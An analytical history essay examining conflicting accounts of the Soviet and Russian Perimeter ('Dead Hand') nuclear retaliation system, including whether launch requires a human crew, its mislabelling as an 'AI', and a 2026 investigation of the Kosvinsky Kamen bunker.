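Perimeter had been on combat duty for almost nine years before the public heard of it. On October 8, 1993, Blair wrote in *The New York Times* that the Soviet Union had found a way to launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if an attack killed its top commanders or cut them off. People have argued ever since about how much of the process is automatic. The nickname "Dead Hand" has added to the confusion, because journalists nearly always use it to mean Perimeter itself, but many of them describe the fully automatic version.

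### Blair's article and Yarynich's reply

According to Blair, the General Staff starts the process by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker, most likely one at Chekhov, 40 miles south of Moscow. The message carries part of the code that unblocks the missiles, and it allows the bunker to act alone. Electronic devices there register a break in communications with the General Staff and detect nuclear explosions nearby. The equipment then forms and transmits the launch order, while a small team carries out some mechanical procedures.

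These are nearly the same conditions that Yarynich later gave in his book, because he was Blair's source. The two men differ on one step. Blair says the equipment forms the order, while Yarynich says it cannot do so without the crew.

Blair had once been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, so people took him seriously. The Independent covered his claim the next day and reported that other specialists thought it unlikely but not impossible. Blair also wanted both countries to take their nuclear forces off alert, and he wanted Washington to revoke any standing permission for its commanders to launch without civilian approval. His claim about a doomsday machine that needed almost no people strengthened the case for these changes, but he was even-handed and called the American arrangements a version of the same thing.

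Yarynich replied in the same newspaper on February 1, 1994, under the headline "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", which referred to the crew. (One published reference list dates the reply to 1993, but that would be eight months before the article it answers.) According to the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), Yarynich's correction was that the rockets and missiles could carry out an order without people, but people in a protected command post still had to make the final decision.

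In 2006 Podvig told a reader of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that Blair "mixes different aspects of the problem". Podvig wrote that a missile could leave its silo without any action by its division or regiment, but that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. His criticism explains most of the misunderstanding, but Blair also described the bunker's equipment as composing the order itself, and either he or Yarynich must be wrong about that.

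### What Soviet officials told American interviewers

At about the same time, other former Soviet officials gave Americans conflicting accounts of Perimeter in interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published in 1995 as part of a study for the Pentagon.

General Korobushin, the "father" of the system, said it would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every command center and killed every leader. Katayev also called it completely automatic, and said it was definitely working by the early 1980s. But Viktor Surikov, a deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, said he had helped design an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

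If Surikov was right, Korobushin, the general who described the system as automatic, had advised against making it so. He may have used the word as Blair did, for everything that happens once the order is on its way. But that reading is a little strained, since a system that works after every command center is lost could not depend on a crew in a bunker.

Katayev's account is easier to discount than Korobushin's. His date is too early for a system that Yarynich was still repairing in 1984, and he did not specialize in command systems. Hoffman, who knew Katayev's papers better than almost anyone, followed Yarynich on this question. Belyakov's 1985 complaint about the neglect of full automation also fits Surikov's story much better than Katayev's. Korobushin, by contrast, had the rank and was directly involved, and nobody seems to have asked him to explain the contradiction.

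### The books, and the attention of 2009

Yarynich published *C3* in 2003 through the Center for Defense Information, Blair's organization in Washington, rather than in Moscow. Blair's article had given a general picture of the system, and the book added the sequence of steps, the three conditions for the crew, and the time a launch order needs to reach the missiles. It also described the accident in which most divisions ignored a mistaken command.

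Few people noticed when Blair described a Soviet doomsday device in The New York Times in 1993. In 2007 an essayist for Slate came across the subject in a book review and called it startling. Until then, he would have filed questions about such a device under "apocalyptic film fantasy".

Hoffman's book and Thompson's *Wired* article both appeared in September 2009. Hoffman's main addition was an account of the automatic version that the planners drew up and then dropped, and of the politics around it. Thompson got Yarynich to talk about what he would have done in the bunker, and found senior people on both sides who had never heard of the system.

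The publicity revived the description of Perimeter as "automatic". In a 2009 KPBS radio interview with Thompson, the host cautiously introduced it as "a doomsday machine of sorts". Gizmodo's *Russia's Doomsday Machine* was less careful, describing a device that would "automatically launch missile strikes" and mentioning the safeguards only afterwards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) noted that the real system was less automatic than the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, but it put the decision in the hands of "a single man" with a launch button, although neither Hoffman nor Yarynich describes a one-man crew.

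According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson also told reporters that Perimeter was "still in place" but "on lower alert". Newspapers announced the system's return in 2026, although it had never been reported as gone.

### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

According to Hoffman's tribute in West Hawaii Today, Yarynich told him that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity". The secret was well kept even inside the Soviet government. Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet side in arms negotiations while engineers were building the system, told Thompson, "I was never told about Perimeter." When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about the system, Woolsey said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Yet Woolsey had been running the CIA when Blair's article appeared in 1993, and the agency's own analysts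 had identified a Soviet communications rocket in 1985. He may have forgotten, or he may have preferred not to confirm anything. If he did not know, then even disclosure in a newspaper had failed to make Perimeter a deterrent.

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, both thought Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage in which Zheleznyakov says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

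This explains why the Soviets could tolerate the secrecy but not why they wanted it, since telling the Americans would not have made Soviet leaders less calm. Habit and fear of being targeted are more likely reasons. The claim about restraint also rests on what two men recalled many years later. Belyakov, writing in 1985, wanted to tell the adversary about automatic retaliation, so at least one senior official at the time saw the matter much as Yarynich did.

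### How Perimeter came to be called an AI

In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the technology site Engadget ran an excerpt from *The New Fire*, a book on AI and war by the American policy scholars Imbrie and Buchanan. The excerpt describes a much simpler system than the headline suggests: *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*.

In their account, the system was "programmed with a series of if-then commands", and the decision to launch would ultimately pass to "a lowly bunker officer". This is roughly Yarynich's checklist, with a person making the final decision.

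The headline has some support, because further down Imbrie and Buchanan group Perimeter with "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, which researchers in the 1980s counted as AI. But in the same sentence they also apply the term to SAGE, an American air-defense network of the 1950s that processed radar data, so they are probably using it loosely. Nothing in the excerpt suggests that Perimeter learned from data, weighed uncertain evidence or did anything else that a reader in 2022 would have called "AI".

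The excerpt also correctly dates Perimeter's deployment to within two years of Petrov's 1983 false alarm, but it suggests that the false alarm led to the system. Work on the command rockets had begun nine years before the false alarm.

In Yarynich's account, the equipment can be wrong about whether a bomb has gone off or whether a telephone line still works, and those errors would matter because of what the crew might do next. The equipment does not judge whether to retaliate. The headline is therefore misleading, because it suggests an AI deciding on nuclear war, where the danger would be the computer's bad judgment.

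### The mountain in the Urals

On September 26, 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded, published a joint investigation of a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The Russian military calls the bunker Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) says reporters spent months in 2024 copying more than two million Russian procurement documents from a public database, through servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, while the authorities tried to restrict access.

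The orders show a very large building project that accelerated in 2018. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) lists about 20,000 metric tons of steel and at least 24 underground chambers, with some 2.5 kilometers between the main and emergency exits. In 2020 alone, contractors used 361 kilometers of cable, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. They also bought earthquake-resistant air conditioning, and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of excavated rock.

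The Dossier Center also found a photograph of a poster with the history of the military unit that runs the site, and Podvig published a translation. According to the poster, designers first proposed a command post of "absolute" protection in the second half of the 1970s. In 1981 surveyors measured how well the mountain's rock conducted electricity and concluded that the rock was unusually transparent to radio waves. Construction began in 1982 under the code name Grot.

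Grot was the site of Yarynich's radio test in November 1983. The poster describes the bunker as a backup central command post for the Rocket Forces, as Hoffman did. It therefore supports the place, code name and purpose in Hoffman's account of the test, and it comes from the Russian military, not from Yarynich or anyone he talked to.

Danwatch wrote that military analysts had for decades believed that Kosvinsky, the newer Urals site, was dormant. But at least one prominent analyst, Blair, had written by 2006 that the site restored Russia's confidence that it could retaliate.

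Podvig rejected the word "reactivated" within days. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He accepts that the upgrade was large but sees no sign that it changed how Russian nuclear command works. Nor does he see it as a sign of paranoia in the Kremlin, since any nuclear power wants a command system that can survive an attack. He also objects to treating the mountain as the whole system. Object 1335 is one of many reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft, and the command rockets are one of several channels for sending orders to the missiles. The Dossier Center had interviewed Podvig for its own story, which he thought was the best of the three and the only one that didn't claim the system had been revived.

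One date appears to contradict him. According to The Insider, a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility went on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. Read literally, this would mean the bunker had not been on duty before. But the poster records a unit with a long history of operations at the site, so Andreyev was more likely describing the rebuilt complex with its new equipment. Even on the literal reading, the bunker would have entered service for the first time in 2023 rather than being reactivated.

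### "Automated" or "automatic"

The most serious claim of 2026 comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component for it. Khalin writes for *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the Rocket Forces. In 2022 he reported that Object 1335 was preparing to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty. He has since written that Russia's leaders can carry out retaliation in both "automated" and "automatic" modes.

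The words "automated" and "automatic" are as similar in Russian as they are in English, but they mean different things to an engineer. Yarynich described an "automated" system, in which the crew decides, whereas an "automatic" one would need no further human decision after the leadership had switched it on. Khodorkovsky calls this difference "enormous" because the officer in the bunker can hesitate, doubt the readings and check them again.

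Podvig thinks the difference is small, as his red light example implies. He also says the capability is not new. Once the leadership has given its authorization, the system needs only confirmation of an attack, so it could have run without people in the 1980s too.

This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's 2006 denial that Perimeter had an automatic response. The accounts differ partly because he was describing different things. In 2006 he meant Perimeter in the narrow sense, a set of rockets that relay an order from somewhere else. In 2026 he was writing about the whole command system, including the posts where the order originates. A post can operate automatically even if the rockets it commands only relay its orders. Still, his 2006 readers would not have guessed that the Soviets already had the basic elements of an automatic response.

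It is even harder to reconcile with Yarynich, who said that the equipment could not prepare an order without the crew. Podvig argues that a machine could follow a rule with fixed conditions. That is true, but it does not show that anyone had connected the sensors to the transmitter. Yarynich's account is better supported for the 1980s, because he had worked on the equipment in 1984 and Podvig cites no document or witness for an automatic mode in that decade.

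Yarynich's direct knowledge of Perimeter dated from the 1980s, so his account cannot confirm or refute what Khalin says about the system today. Khalin worked on the upgrade, so he is as well placed to describe the new equipment as Yarynich was to describe the old. The procurement documents do not settle the question either, since an order for cable does not show whether a person has to approve a launch.

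Khalin has reasons to make the system sound formidable, since he was writing for old colleagues about his own work. He is also a retired general who has published such claims in Russia more than once, which would be unlikely if the authorities objected, so they may be content for foreign governments to read that retaliation is certain. Yarynich had wanted Moscow to tell its adversaries about Perimeter, but he wanted them to know about a system with people in it.

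Khalin's claim is also narrower than many of the headlines. He writes that the equipment can strike automatically, but not that Russia keeps it in that mode, and neither Podvig nor Khodorkovsky suggests that it does. Someone in the leadership would still have to choose automatic mode, presumably in a crisis.
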